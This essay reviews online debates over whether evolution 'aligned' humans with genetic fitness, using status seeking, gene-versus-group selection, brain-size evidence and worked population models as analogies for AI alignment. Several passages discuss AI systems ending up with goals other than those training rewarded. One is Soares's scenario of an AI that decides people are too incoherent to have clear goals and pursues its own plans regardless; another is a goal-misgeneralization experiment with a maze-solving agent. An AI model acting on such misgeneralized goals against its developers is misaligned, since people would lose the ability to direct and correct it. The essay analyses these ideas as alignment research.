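Most of Tyre's evidence is about the present. Cultures vary enormously in what earns status, yet people reliably learn what earns it in their own. Some then make plans that take decades. A scientist may spend a career trying to raise a citation score, and others pursue money, technical skill or military success. Tyre adopts the economist Robin Hanson's view that seeking status, and associating with people who have it, explains a huge part of human activity. He concludes that the usual story about condoms doesn't apply to status.

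He suggests two reasons why selection might have produced a desire for status rather than fitness. Wanting status may have raised fitness more in the ancestral environment than wanting fitness would have, or the desire for status may have been easier to build into a brain.

Tyre later said that the post was badly written and deserved the pushback it got. In his restatement, he says that evolution did not succeed at aligning humans. He was disputing one explanation of the failure, which he had himself believed around 2020. According to this explanation, evolution could never have made people want fitness, because it can only attach desires to things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste or an orgasm. In this account, the result is a jumble of separate desires, which Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) called "godshatter".

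Male sexual preferences fit this explanation. Men are attracted to visible signs of youth and health, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. Tyre could not list similar signs for status. People even want prestige on internet forums, where they never see each other's faces. Tyre infers that evolution can sometimes direct a person's whole intelligence towards an abstract concept, although this doesn't show that alignment is easy.

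Steven Byrnes disputed that a concept of social status is at work. His example was Bob, who at lunch wants to sit at the cool kids' table and at dinner dreams of being a movie star. An observer can describe both as status-seeking, but Bob may never have connected them. Byrnes suggested that a system deep in the brain marks each imagined future as desirable, and Bob then plans how to bring it about. Similarly, a caveman could plan to eat meat on some days and vegetables on others without having a single concept of eating.

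Tyre replied that people from very different starting points pursue prestige, even when it takes unfamiliar forms. He saw this as evidence that they have an implicit concept of prestige connected to their planning, though he granted that a collection of narrow adaptations was the default hypothesis. This evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, since Byrnes also expects people to make flexible, long-term plans for whatever the deeper system marks as desirable.

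Byrnes also suggests how the drive could reach internet forums. He proposes an innate reward, Approval Reward, that occurs mainly when someone else, especially a friend or idol, has good feelings about you while thinking about you or dealing with you. It has to begin with people meeting in person, but similar situations, including online ones, can then trigger it. He thinks this works only for certain social goals. Fitness would be much harder to reward, partly because nobody can observe a person's inclusive fitness until after they have died.

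If Byrnes is right, Tyre's example still shows that evolution can produce a drive that leads people to plan long-term and that works in unfamiliar settings, which is more than one would expect from a taste for sugar. But it doesn't show that evolution can make people want an arbitrary abstract concept.

Another commenter thought that Tyre had mixed up several things. Status isn't special in that people use their understanding of the world to pursue it and plan for it over years, since they also plan for years around having children. The "godshatter" argument is about whether people's motives work together towards a single purpose, and whether that purpose matches something one can specify without first looking at what people want. The commenter thought both were rare, and had never seen anyone define status precisely enough to check the second.

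### Whether the desire for status survived intact

Several commenters gave examples of the status drive misfiring. People argue with strangers online, become very good at obscure hobbies, or play the hero in a computer game. They work hard to improve their game characters, or attach themselves from a distance to Taylor Swift or LeBron James, and get little status in the outside world for it.

One commenter noticed that people judge fitness against a precise ideal and count the failures, but start from a vague idea of status and count the successes. A later reviewer of the post was unimpressed by the examples of status-seeking misfiring, because people want "human status", which can include standing in a hobby or a game. But the reviewer thought the best objection was that the concept of status is based on what people already seek. If human genes had led people to seek slightly different things,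 we would call those things status. The reviewer gave the example of grooming, which is a mark of status among some primates. Learning this had not made the reviewer want to be groomed more often.

It is also unclear how much the environment has changed for the drive for status. A commenter pointed out that people design schools, armies and companies around the desire for status, and use titles and ceremonies to draw attention to it. Culture changes faster than genes, so culture may have adapted to the drive. This would explain why status still motivates people so well. It would also make status a poor example of a goal surviving in a foreign environment, because people would have rebuilt the environment to suit it.

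Others wondered whether status is just a form of power. Cannell regards it as a proxy for empowerment, his term for influence over the future, which helps with most goals. If so, Tyre's case has the same problem as Grace's, because evolution would not have needed to instil the goal of seeking status separately. Byrnes disagreed. He thinks the genome builds in a drive for status, more strongly in some people than in others.

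When someone asked how Tyre could tell a drive that had survived from one that modern life had distorted, he answered, "Eye-balling it?" and hoped that commenters would help. He had already worried in a footnote to the original post that "social status" might be a name for whichever parts of the ancestral drive happened to survive.

Sotala was more sympathetic to Tyre's post. In April 2024 he responded to it with the argument of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He wrote that it is meaningless to say evolution failed to align people with fitness, and that the drives it did give them have mostly continued to work well. He still considered a left turn likely, but thought it might be much milder than people usually imply. Someone replied that, by this standard, humans would be aligned as long as they had any values at all.

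That reply is a little unfair to Sotala, who requires the old drives to have lasted. But it is close to the objection most of Tyre's critics raised, that evolution wasn't aiming for status. One critic compared evolution to a training process that happens to produce an AI obsessed with paperclips and then makes it ever better at wanting them. Nobody would call that a success unless they had asked for paperclips. Another thought the hard part of alignment was choosing an AI's goals, since anyone who studies a coherent agent afterwards will find some pattern in what it wants. Tyre called this "super relevant" and agreed that evolution had failed at its own goal, but he was still impressed that it had connected planning to an abstract concept at all.

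### Fixing the target in advance

Dynomight tried to meet this objection by choosing the goals before judging how well people pursue them. Modern people spend a lot of time watching short videos on their phones, but this shouldn't count as an alignment success, because evolution never favoured it. Avoiding starvation is a fairer test, since it mattered for reproduction in the ancestral environment. Dynomight therefore took seven goals from a 2010 psychological model based on how goals relate to reproduction, and scored how strongly modern people pursue each, with 10 meaning as strongly as their ancestors did.

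| Goal | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 |
| Self-protection | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average is 8.2, but Dynomight admits to making up the numbers, which are most useful for comparing the goals. Status ranks first, so Tyre chose the most favourable example on the list. Parenting, the goal closest to fitness, ranks second to last. Dynomight also treats success on a goal as evidence of alignment but doesn't draw much from failure, because evolution might not have favoured that goal strongly, so the test is unlikely to produce evidence against alignment.

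People could do well on all seven goals and still have low fitness. Dynomight points to a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 children, far more than anyone could have by pursuing the seven goals well. Evolution may have been effective at instilling each goal without producing a set of goals that still leads to high fitness in the modern world.

Researchers have also defined status independently of Tyre's argument, but they divide it into two kinds. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, distinguishes between dominance, which comes from aggression, threats and intimidation, and prestige, which comes from being competent or useful to others. Most of Tyre's examples are about prestige. To show that the desire for status as a whole had survived, he would also need to show that people still pursue dominance as their ancestors did, or explain why dominance doesn't count.

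Tyre inferred his target largely from how people behave now, but his claim could still turn out to be wrong. Byrnes suggests that people may become addicted to flattering digital friends, which would satisfy the desire for approval without giving them any standing among other people. This would separate approval from status roughly as contraception separated sex from reproduction. One of Dynomight's readers expects people to resist, arguing that most find the idea of AI friends horrifying and won't accept substitutes for relationships. If people did come to prefer the admiration of machines, it would count against Tyre's claim only if he had ruled out in advance that such admiration is a new kind of status.

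## What natural selection favours, and whether it has goals

Whether evolution succeeded with humans depends on what it was optimizing, if anything. LessWrong's reference page on evolution gives a single clear criterion, "relative reproductive fitness". Cannell instead counts total copies of the genes that define the human species. He calls arguments over the exact definition "irrelevant and uninteresting" in a footnote to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. TekhneMakre replied that evolution promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, and does not optimize for the number of copies.

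The two measures usually agree, because a gene that helps its carriers raise more young increases both its number of copies and its share. In a comment under Soares's post, TekhneMakre wrote that counting descendants is a reasonable approximation but fails when someone's actions noticeably change the size of the whole population. Humans have greatly changed the size of their population, so the choice of measure matters here.

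### TekhneMakre's two genes

TekhneMakre separated the measures by imagining two genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but each copy of A makes the whole species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than other members, but each copy of B makes the whole species reproduce slightly more.

Suppose that carriers of A leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, and that everyone's offspring fall by 20% times A's share of the population, p. (These numbers are invented, and each animal carries one copy of the gene or none.) If a non-carrier would leave one offspring in a population without A, the averages are

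carriers: 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p)

non-carriers: 1 − 0.2p

The harm falls equally on both, so it cancels out of the comparison between them. The odds of A, p / (1 − p), grow by a factor of 1.05 every generation however much damage A does. To go from 1% to 99%, the odds must rise 9,801-fold, which takes about 190 generations. Meanwhile the mean number of offspring, (1 + 0.05p)(1 − 0.2p), keeps falling:

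| Generation | Share of A | Mean offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.91 |
| 150 | 94% | 0.85 |
| 190 | 99% | 0.84 |

If one offspring per animal keeps the population stable, a species in which every animal carries A shrinks by 16% per generation. At that rate, a million animals become fewer than a hundred in 53 generations. Nothing in this calculation slows the spread of A as the population shrinks.

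The measures diverge even more clearly for gene B, which has the same numbers in reverse. If there are 500 carriers and 500 non-carriers, the carriers leave about 522 offspring and the others 550. B now has more copies than before, but its share has fallen from 50% to 48.7%. If the species had unlimited room, B would keep gaining copies for about twenty generations while losing share in every one, so someone who judged it by its copies would call it a success even though selection was removing it. After that its copies would decline too, and eventually it would disappear.

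One commenter said they would change their mind if a simulation or a convincing argument showed B becoming common. B can't become common in a single well-mixed population.

Another commenter thought that such cases discredit relative frequency as a measure. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. If the species died out, the gene's score would be unclear. The reply was that extinction is a failure only by some outside standard, since selection has no means of avoiding it. The user Kenoubi made the objection more precisely under Soares's post. The genes found in living things have become more common relative to their rivals, but they also belong to species that did not die out, so relative frequency can't fully explain which organisms exist. TekhneMakre accepted this, but did not think it explained much about how brains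 evolved.

Real genes can behave worse than gene A. An animal with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half of its young, but a gene drive gets into more than half. Suppose a drive reaches 90% of its carrier's young but reduces the number of young by 30%. A carrier that would have had ten young has seven, and about six of them inherit the drive. An ordinary gene would have reached five of the ten. The drive can therefore spread even though it harms the animals that carry it. One commenter believed that much of the DNA in many species is roughly of this kind.

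### Selection between groups

Cannell accepted that A would spread at first, but argued that selection acts on species as well as genes, because both replicate and vary. If A does too much damage, the species or local group that carries it will lose out to others, which creates pressure for defences against such genes. He cited organisms' defences against transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) and retroviruses. He also noted that a species consists of local groups, each divided into smaller ones, and that limited movement between them slows the spread of harmful genes.

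The defences are weaker evidence for his view than they look. A gene drive harms the other genes in the same animal by reducing the number of offspring that can inherit them. As another commenter pointed out, a mutation that disables the drive can therefore spread without any competition between species. By contrast, an animal that switched off its own copy of gene A would lose the 5% advantage, while the benefit would be spread thinly over the whole population. No gene gains by suppressing A, so only selection between groups could stop it.

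Dividing the population can make that happen. Suppose that two islands have 1,000 animals each, and that A harms only animals on the same island. With the numbers used above, one generation has this effect:

| | Carriers of A | Others | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First island, before | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| First island, after | 775 | 82 | 90.4% |
| Second island, before | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Second island, after | 103 | 882 | 10.4% |
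| Both, before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Both, after | 878 | 964 | 47.7% |

A's share rises on each island but falls overall, because the island with fewer carriers of A shrinks less. Cannell had this kind of selection between groups in mind, and it can work against selection within groups.

However, this result depends on the model's assumptions. If the animals move freely and all suffer the average harm, A rises to 51.2%. A also rises to 50.4% if the animals stay put but produce many more young than can survive, so that each island fills up again to its limit of 1,000. TekhneMakre had said that the two-gene argument depends on a species having limited room, and that a growing species soon runs out of it. The argument doesn't need this condition in a well-mixed population, but when the animals stay on their islands, the condition determines which gene becomes more common.

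According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selection between groups is most effective when groups are small, their members are closely related, they rarely exchange migrants, and failed groups die out without leaving survivors to join new ones. These conditions seem so rare that most biologists think cooperation is unlikely to have evolved this way, though the debate continues.

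Other biologists are more sympathetic to part of Cannell's position. *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary* (2017) describes growing attention to selection that acts at several levels at once, possibly in opposite directions. *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning* (2026) reports a growing consensus that group selection can be informative as part of multilevel selection theory. *The importance of selection at the level of the pair* (2013) treats the theory as settled enough that the importance of group selection is now just an empirical question, and allows that selection between individuals may be the most common case. So Cannell is right that selection can operate above the level of the gene or the individual, but this doesn't show how strong such selection was among human ancestors, and he offers no estimate.

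His argument also requires differences between species to result from selection on species. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (2025) explains a distinction that biologists drew in the 1980s between species selection and species "sorting". If grey squirrels are better foragers than red ones and drive them to extinction, the grey species survives only because individual grey squirrels outcompeted individual red ones. If humans outnumber chimpanzees because individual humans were good at getting food and fighting off rivals, their numbers are likewise a by-product of selection on individuals, and don't show that selection was aiming for species with large populations.

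### Where human brains came from

TekhneMakre replied to Cannell that selection between species exists, but that the "vast vast majority" of the optimization came from genes competing within a population. Another commenter objected that selection between species was nothing new, since some species have always left more descendant species than others, as the ancestors of mammals did. The commenter still agreed that more selection happens within species.

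Fossils can partly test whether large brains evolved through selection between species or mainly within them. If selection acted between species, each species should have kept roughly the same brain size while it lasted, and larger-brained species should have survived or split into new species more often. If it acted mainly within species, brains should have grown over the time each species existed. Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed selection between species as the explanation for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees).

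In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 measurements of braincase volume to separate trends within species from trends between species. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree because the fossils' ages, body sizes and relationships are uncertain. Relative to body size, brains grew over time within species, and there was no separate trend between species. They conclude that changes within populations account for all of the increase in relative brain size.

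Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite an analysis by Du and colleagues that attributes 64% to 88% of the growth in brain size to change within lineages, depending on how many hominin species one recognizes. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) casts doubt on this explanation, because brain size often stayed the same for long periods, whereas change within species should have made the growth smoother.

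On balance this evidence favours TekhneMakre, but 64% would not be a vast majority, and brain size is a crude measure of how selection built a brain. More importantly, selection "within a species" includes competition between tribes as well as between individuals. If groups with cleverer members displaced their neighbours, the fossils would also show brains growing within a species. The evidence therefore counts against species selection as the main cause of large brains, but doesn't show how much group selection contributed.

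Cannell thought that none of this mattered. He pointed to large corporations, which mostly pursue profit even if most of their innovation comes from internal competition. That comparison works as long as internal competition rewards people for making the company money. If departments can win bigger budgets by sabotaging one another, the company will get better saboteurs and lower profits, as with gene A. The level at which selection acted is therefore relevant, because competition at one level doesn't always serve success at the next.

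### General Evolution and Lineage Evolution

The two returned to this disagreement in their October 2023 dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* TekhneMakre suspected that they were talking about different processes and gave each a name.

General Evolution is the tendency of any pattern that makes itself more common to become a larger part of the world. These patterns can be genes, organisms, ideas or combinations of them. If General Evolution had a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are), it would be roughly that "there should be things that make many copies of themselves". A Lineage Evolution is the history of selection that led to one species. Human-evolution, for example, runs from the first living thing through each ancestor species to modern humans. At every step, selection favoured genes that led their carriers to make those genes more common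 in the next generation.

"Humans" is ambiguous too, since it can mean individuals or humanity as a whole. TekhneMakre read the original argument as comparing individual humans with Human-evolution, and took Cannell to be comparing humanity with General Evolution. TekhneMakre thought Cannell might well be right about his own comparison, but that it was the wrong one to make, because Human-evolution did almost all the work of designing humans.

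Cannell did not adopt these terms and treated fitness as a single quantity that can be measured for an individual, a population or a species. He again set aside the failures of individuals. To make the level of selection relevant, TekhneMakre would have to show that it implied a measure other than fitness, and that humans scored badly on that measure.

Nobody could meet that demand using relative frequency, because it can't measure the success of humanity as a whole. All the variants of human genes together make up 100% of the human gene pool, whether there are eight billion people or eight thousand. For the same reason, Cannell can't say that humans do well by every reasonable measure. Relative frequency is a reasonable measure, as the two-gene case shows, but it doesn't distinguish a thriving species from a dying one because it only compares genes within a species. It can still be used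 to ask whether people take opportunities to increase their own genes' share, which is what TekhneMakre had been asking all along.

### Naming the target afterwards

TekhneMakre had a more general objection to Cannell's choice of target. If someone runs a huge search and then declares its most extreme result to have been the target all along, they will never find any misalignment. TekhneMakre called this a "retcon", a term for rewriting a story's past to fit a later instalment. With evolution, one can see what the search favours by watching which genes spread, and then ask whether the result matches.

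Parts of Cannell's post are open to this charge. In one footnote, he warns against defining peak fitness as anything but "the species currently smiling from on top a giant heap of utility". In the comments, he defines a process's utility function as whatever quantity describes the direction in which the process moves, which for evolution is how common a pattern is. With this definition, a process always moves towards its goal, because the goal is defined by the direction it moves in.

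Cannell replied that he had already said failure would look like a record of extinct civilizations. This answers the charge that he made misalignment impossible by definition, but his standard is very low, because it counts everything short of extinction as a success.

TekhneMakre tried to restate Cannell's view as the claim that there is a single overarching process, and that any apparent misalignment is just a relationship between two of its parts. Cannell agreed that there is one process with competing parts, and said that any two different parts are always misaligned to some degree. He thought the important question was whether the misalignment between human genes and human minds had been large enough to destroy the genes.

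Later in the thread, Cannell wrote that he hoped for an eventual "decoupling" from the genes' goal, since the alternative was to be fruitful and multiply forever. A critic answered that this hope was itself misalignment with evolution. Cannell replied that he wanted to leave behind only biological evolution, which the evolution of ideas and information was already displacing. He admitted he was somewhat misaligned with a measure that counts literal DNA, but said he was increasingly aligned with more general measures.

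The objection is strongest here. The original argument was about the process that shaped human brains, which worked on genes. If the evolution of information becomes the relevant process once people abandon genes, Cannell can redescribe a departure from the old target as progress towards a new one. He openly distinguished the two kinds of evolution, but his claim that evolution solved alignment can only be about genetic evolution.

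### TekhneMakre's change of view

During the dialogue, TekhneMakre changed position more than anyone else in the dispute except Tekofsky, and TekhneMakre's change, unlike hers, affects the argument about AI. TekhneMakre had previously said that evolution "searches for" or "promotes" certain genes, but had not objected when others attributed a utility function to it, and had argued that humans were misaligned with it. TekhneMakre now thought Cannell was right to reject the claim of misalignment, but for the wrong reason. TekhneMakre's new view was that evolution has no utility function for humans to be misaligned with, produces organisms without planning ahead, and isn't a general, strategic optimizer.

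Cannell had not expected this argument in his favour, and he disagreed with it. Evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and give the better ones more offspring, plainly optimize for the score that the programmer chose. In nature the physical world determines how many offspring each organism has, but he thought this made no difference in principle. He defined an optimizer as a system that uses energy to push a population of replicators away from randomness in some direction, and he defined its utility function as that direction. For evolution, the direction is fitness in the current environment.

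Cannell also proposed a way to measure this. A simulation detailed enough to predict the fitness of any genome could be used to greatly compress the record of all the DNA that has ever existed, because it would predict many of the sequences that survived. A record of random sequences would not compress at all. He argued that the amount of compression measures how much optimization has gone into fitness.

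The idea is attractive, but he goes too far when he says that compression is possible only because of fitness. Offspring inherit copies of their parents' DNA, so the record would be highly repetitive even if chance alone decided who reproduced. One would have to subtract the compression from copying before the rest could measure selection.

Cannell's definition also makes it very easy for a process to count as having a goal. In a separate argument over whether evolution counts as reinforcement learning, he said that natural selection has no reward function, and compared the tendency of replicators to replicate with the tendency of entropy to increase. A gas that spreads through a room increases entropy, but that is not the kind of alignment that would reassure an engineer. If evolution has a direction only in this sense, it is odd to credit it with solving a problem.

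TekhneMakre agreed that evolution optimizes, in the sense that it makes unlikely outcomes happen. A program that searches for fast chip layouts does too. It produces designs far better than chance, but has no preferences about the rest of the world or the distant future. TekhneMakre called such preferences an "agent-utility function" and thought that no form of evolution has one, but that humanity arguably does, since people have hopes such as a flourishing civilization that spreads between galaxies and makes art.

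### Two kinds of misalignment

TekhneMakre replaced "misalignment" with two terms. Selection-misalignment occurs when a powerful process selects for X and produces a strategic agent that pursues Y, which doesn't look like X. Values-misalignment occurs when one agent makes another, and the second pursues a goal that undermines the first agent's goals.

| | Selection-misalignment | Values-misalignment |
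|---|---|---|
| What makes the agent | A selection process | Another agent |
| What the agent departs from | What the process selected for | What its maker wants |
| Does it apply to humans and evolution? | Yes | No |

Humans are selection-misaligned with Human-evolution, both individually and collectively. TekhneMakre thought it made little sense to ask whether humans are also selection-misaligned with General Evolution, because General Evolution is so weak.

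Selection-misalignment is close to what alignment researchers already called inner misalignment, and TekhneMakre wondered whether the two were the same. The new term has the advantage of not implying that the outer process wants anything. This answers Symons's point that no designer wanted people to maximize fitness, because people's goals can differ from the criterion that shaped them even if nobody chose that criterion.

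Saying that a process selects for X doesn't settle what X is. Someone who agrees with Sotala will name particular traits instead of fitness, and by that criterion people would be much less selection-misaligned.

Soares had anticipated part of TekhneMakre's change of view. A year earlier, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he had raised and accepted the objection that it is meaningless to ask what evolution wanted, but added that this was "not exactly making the situation any better". He argued that people wouldn't particularly care if evolution could shout that it wanted them to stick to their genes, and that evolution is in fact too incoherent to shout anything. He feared that an AI would regard people in the same way. It might notice that on some interpretations people would object to its plans, decide that they were too incoherent to have clear goals, and carry on.

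TekhneMakre thought the warning survived for a different reason. AI developers have values, but they shape the AI directly through the criteria they use to decide which changes to keep. They try ideas, keep the ones that do something impressive, and patch the behaviour they dislike. With unlimited time for patching, the AI might come to reflect everything they care about, just as selection with unlimited time might give people an explicit desire for fitness. But the AI may become powerful well before then. Human evolution is evidence about how a selection criterion shapes an agent, whether or not anyone chose the criterion.

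TekhneMakre's reason is better because it explains why the human case is relevant to whether an AI would have the wrong goals. Soares describes how such an AI might treat people, but he has to assume that its goals are wrong.

Selection-misalignment is not bad in itself. Suppose that engineers train a cleaning robot by scoring how tidy a room looks to its camera. If the robot ends up wanting the room to be clean, it is selection-misaligned, but it has the goal the engineers hoped for. A robot with the goal that training selected for would want a tidy camera image, and it may push the rubbish behind the sofa. People, too, are mostly glad that their own goals are not the ones selection favoured. The human case can show that agents depart from their selection criteria, but because humans had no maker with values, it can't show whether such a departure will be good or bad for one.

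By this definition, people are misaligned with selection if they pursue something unlike what selection favoured, no matter how many people there are. TekhneMakre also expected people to score very badly on fitness once they had the power to get what they wanted. Cannell would not count this prediction as evidence, because it hasn't come true.

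## What counts as success, and whether forecasts count as evidence

Cannell and his critics compare today's human population of about 8 billion with different baselines. Cannell compares it with the population of an ordinary great ape species and finds it more than 10,000 times larger. His critics compare it with the population there could be if people cared above all about spreading their genes. Ben Pace, commenting on Soares's post, suspected that such a population would be 10 to 1,000 times the present one, which would put the present population at 0.1% to 10% of what it could be.

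One commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* said that Cannell was emphasizing how much worse humans could have done, for instance if nobody had cared about children or kin, while the commenter was emphasizing how much better they could have done, for instance if men paid to donate sperm. Since both are true, the commenter didn't think this was really a disagreement. But it becomes a disagreement when someone has to decide which comparison matters for AI.

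### A small share of a large maximum

Another commenter in the thread described two possible worlds and asked which one we live in. In the first, human drives serve fitness only while conditions stay fairly close to those of the ancestral environment and people don't become too powerful. The future would then contain only a small fraction of what a humanity fully aligned with fitness would have produced. In the second, the drives keep serving fitness however powerful people become, and the future would contain a large fraction. The commenter thought we probably live in the first world, and that Cannell would say we live in the second.

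Cannell objected that asking for something near the maximum was "uselessly unrealistic", and said that by success he meant only avoiding extinction or something close to it. He thought even the first world would be a partial success if a reasonable number of people survived in biological bodies or detailed simulations, and suggested that a few million might be enough.

The commenter then guessed that if people aligned a superintelligent AI with their own wishes, the future would reach about 1% of the maximum by evolution's standard. Cannell had argued that AI development should go roughly as well for humans as the evolution of brains had gone for genes. By that reasoning, the commenter added, the future would also reach about 1% of the maximum possible value for humans. The commenter called this a failure but Cannell did not, and he thought they might now disagree only about terminology.

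Cannell defended his usage by comparing it to wealth. The most money anyone could have is perhaps $100 trillion, and the richest people have only about a thousandth of that, around $100 billion, but nobody calls them failures at being rich. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it is less helpful for working out what someone wants. If a billionaire could turn $100 billion into $10 trillion by filling in a form but didn't, we would conclude that she cared more about other things. The argument from sperm banks has the same structure, because it concerns an increase that people could easily have but don't pursue.

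A year earlier, in a comment on Soares's post, the user lc had considered a much smaller share, 10⁻¹⁸ of the value that an AI devoted to human satisfaction would have produced. lc wrote that the difference between getting this and getting none was "basically nothing" but "not literally nothing". Both can be true. If the reachable universe could support 10²⁸ people, a share of 10⁻¹⁸ would be 10 billion people, more than are alive today. That outcome would fall almost as far short of the best possible one as extinction would, but the difference would matter greatly to those 10 billion people.

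Cannell's low bar is fair against Yudkowsky, who predicts that AI will kill everyone. As Cannell points out, the usual argument is not that AI will limit people to 1% of the maximum. If an outer objective can survive the arrival of a powerful inner optimizer, that is relevant to a prediction of extinction. But Soares also claimed that the future would not be particularly good if AI cared about goodness only as much as humans care about fitness. To answer this, Cannell would have to show that people should be satisfied with the share human genes got, which he doesn't try to do.

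The verdict also depends on when one measures success. One commenter expected evolution to fail catastrophically even if AI went well, because people might become cyborgs, uploaded minds or swarms of tiny robots without any DNA. The commenter compared judging evolution now to switching on a superintelligent AI and thinking, "Well, it hasn't killed us yet." Someone replied by asking whether photosynthesis had also been a catastrophe for evolution, since the oxygen it released destroyed most life at the time. One reader said it had, because most existing lineages lost everything, while another said it was only a dip before a great increase in diversity.

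### Four claims about learning algorithms

Part of the disagreement came from arguing about several claims at once. A commenter in Cannell's thread separated four of them, with X standing for whatever a learning algorithm rewards:

1. The trained system will not necessarily want X explicitly.
2. The trained system cannot possibly want X explicitly.
3. If developers make no particular effort to ensure alignment, the probability that the system will catastrophically fail to achieve X at all is some number, which the reader has to fill in.
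4. If the system wants Y, which is closely related to X but not the same, it will still end up producing a lot of X.

The commenter expected everyone to accept the first claim and reject the second, but Cannell resisted even the first. He thought that people have always explicitly wanted reproductive fitness to varying degrees, and that one could deny this only by using a pedantic definition. The term "inclusive genetic fitness" did not exist before 1964, which is a good reason not to require that people want the technical concept. But the first claim is only that a system won't necessarily want what its training rewarded, and people who understand fitness today and still don't care about it are enough to support that.

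There was more room for disagreement over the probability of catastrophic failure. The commenter thought Soares would put it at 90% or somewhat more. The commenter's own estimate was perhaps 50% for the kinds of learning algorithm they expected AI developers to use. The commenter refused to give a number for learning algorithms in general without knowing more about them.

The commenter agreed with Cannell that humans today are doing far better than catastrophic failure, but did not think this helped to estimate the probability of such a failure with AI, because evolution is too different from how people will train AI. Steven Byrnes takes a similar view of the analogy in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. On this view, human evolution still refutes the belief that a learning system can never be misaligned with its reward, since one counterexample is enough.

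The fourth claim matters most to the dispute over forecasts. Wanting children and sex has so far produced a great many copies of human genes, but people disagree about whether it will continue to. The commenter thought the claim often fails badly because of Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to stop tracking what they stood for once someone optimizes for them.

### The charge of circularity

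Cannell did not think predictions belonged in the argument. "For rational minds, evidence is strictly historical", he wrote. He based this rule on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, favours the simpler ones, and updates only on data that has arrived, never on its own predictions. He accused his critics of using their own prediction as evidence. He said they predict that AI will destroy humanity, count this as evolution's failure to align humans, and then use that failure as a reason to expect AI to destroy humanity.

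lc's 2022 comment contains a clear example, in an imagined conversation between two people. Person A says that there are 8 billion humans, and that if humanity spreads through space there will be many more living in basically human bodies. Person B replies that this won't last, because misaligned AI will kill everybody. If B is trying to use evolution as evidence that AI will be misaligned, the reply assumes what B is trying to prove. Cannell is right to reject arguments like B's.

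Under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he made the same complaint with a sequence of numbers. Having observed 0, 1, 3, 7, he infers that the pattern is probably

2ⁿ − 1

which makes the next number 15. He said that his critic was rejecting this pattern because the critic predicted that the next number would be 31.

That would be a bad argument, but four numbers don't settle what the pattern is. The formula

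(n³ + 5n) / 6

also gives 0, 1, 3, 7, and then 14. By n = 10, the first formula gives 1,023 and the second only 175. Without further information, it is reasonable to prefer the simpler formula. But anyone who could open the machine that prints the numbers and read its instructions would have better evidence, even though the next number has not yet appeared. The critics were trying to do something similar by looking at people's motives.

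One critic listed observations that people can already make. Nearly everyone whose opinion the critic knew wanted to transcend or end biological life. Rich people spent money on yachts they could have spent on having more children. Most of the people racing to build superintelligent AI were not doing it to spread their genes. From these observations and low birth rates, the critic predicted that humanity would mostly replace DNA-based life, and thought this likely even if AI turned out well. The prediction may be wrong, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that AI will be misaligned. TekhneMakre had the same sort of evidence in mind in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* when arguing that people's intentions are already part of the historical record.

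Cannell had better answers to this than the charge of circularity. He thought the opinions of people in 2023 were a poor guide to the distant future, just as opinions from around 1900 would have been to 2023. He also doubted that most transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from their biological limits, wanted biological life to end. He thought a move beyond biology would not end it, just as biology had not ended geology. The critic admitted that the sample might represent people involved in AI better than it represented humanity. These are good reasons to give the evidence less weight, but not to exclude it.

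Another commenter asked about an AI whose makers could inspect its internal workings and see that it was plotting to kill them. That would be strong evidence of misalignment even while they were still alive. Cannell agreed that observing an AI's mental states would be valid evidence. He objected only to predicting that the AI will kill you and then using the prediction as further evidence. But then his rule doesn't exclude the critics' best argument. The commenter had in mind transhumanists who say they will give up their biological bodies as soon as they can, and people's intentions are also mental states that others can observe, if less reliably.

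A critic under Sotala's post added that a goal can be wrong before anything reveals the problem. A bridge with a corroded cable may carry traffic safely for years, but an engineer who finds the corrosion doesn't need to wait for a collapse. Another comment in that thread described an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that shows how this can happen in machine learning. Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese always placed in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese had earned the same reward during training, so the mouse's training score could not show which it had learned. The commenter, however, used the experiment to argue that the mouse was behaving consistently with its training.

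Cannell replied that one can always imagine an environment in which a practical agent would fail, and that only its results in the real world matter. He is right that an imaginable failure isn't enough. The critics have to show that the new conditions are reasonably likely and that people's present motives would lead them away from fitness under them.

But Cannell also relies on forecasts. He expected AI development to go about as well as brain evolution, and thought that posthuman civilizations would probably run simulations containing vast amounts of human genetic information. If his critics can't use forecasts as evidence, he can't use these to support his view. He could avoid the problem by claiming only that evolution has succeeded so far, as he often does in the comments. One critic took "solved" in his title to mean a solution that stays stable however capable people become. Even if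 that standard is too strict, a solution should at least survive changes that people can already see coming.

### Uploading

The future change that came up most often was uploading, which means copying a person's mind onto a computer and running it there. Uploaded people might keep nearly everything they care about but leave their DNA behind. PashaKamyshev, who argued that people pursue fitness, did not believe uploading was possible. "The gears to ascension" expected to do something like it eventually, but wanted to preserve whatever was equivalent to genetic fitness.

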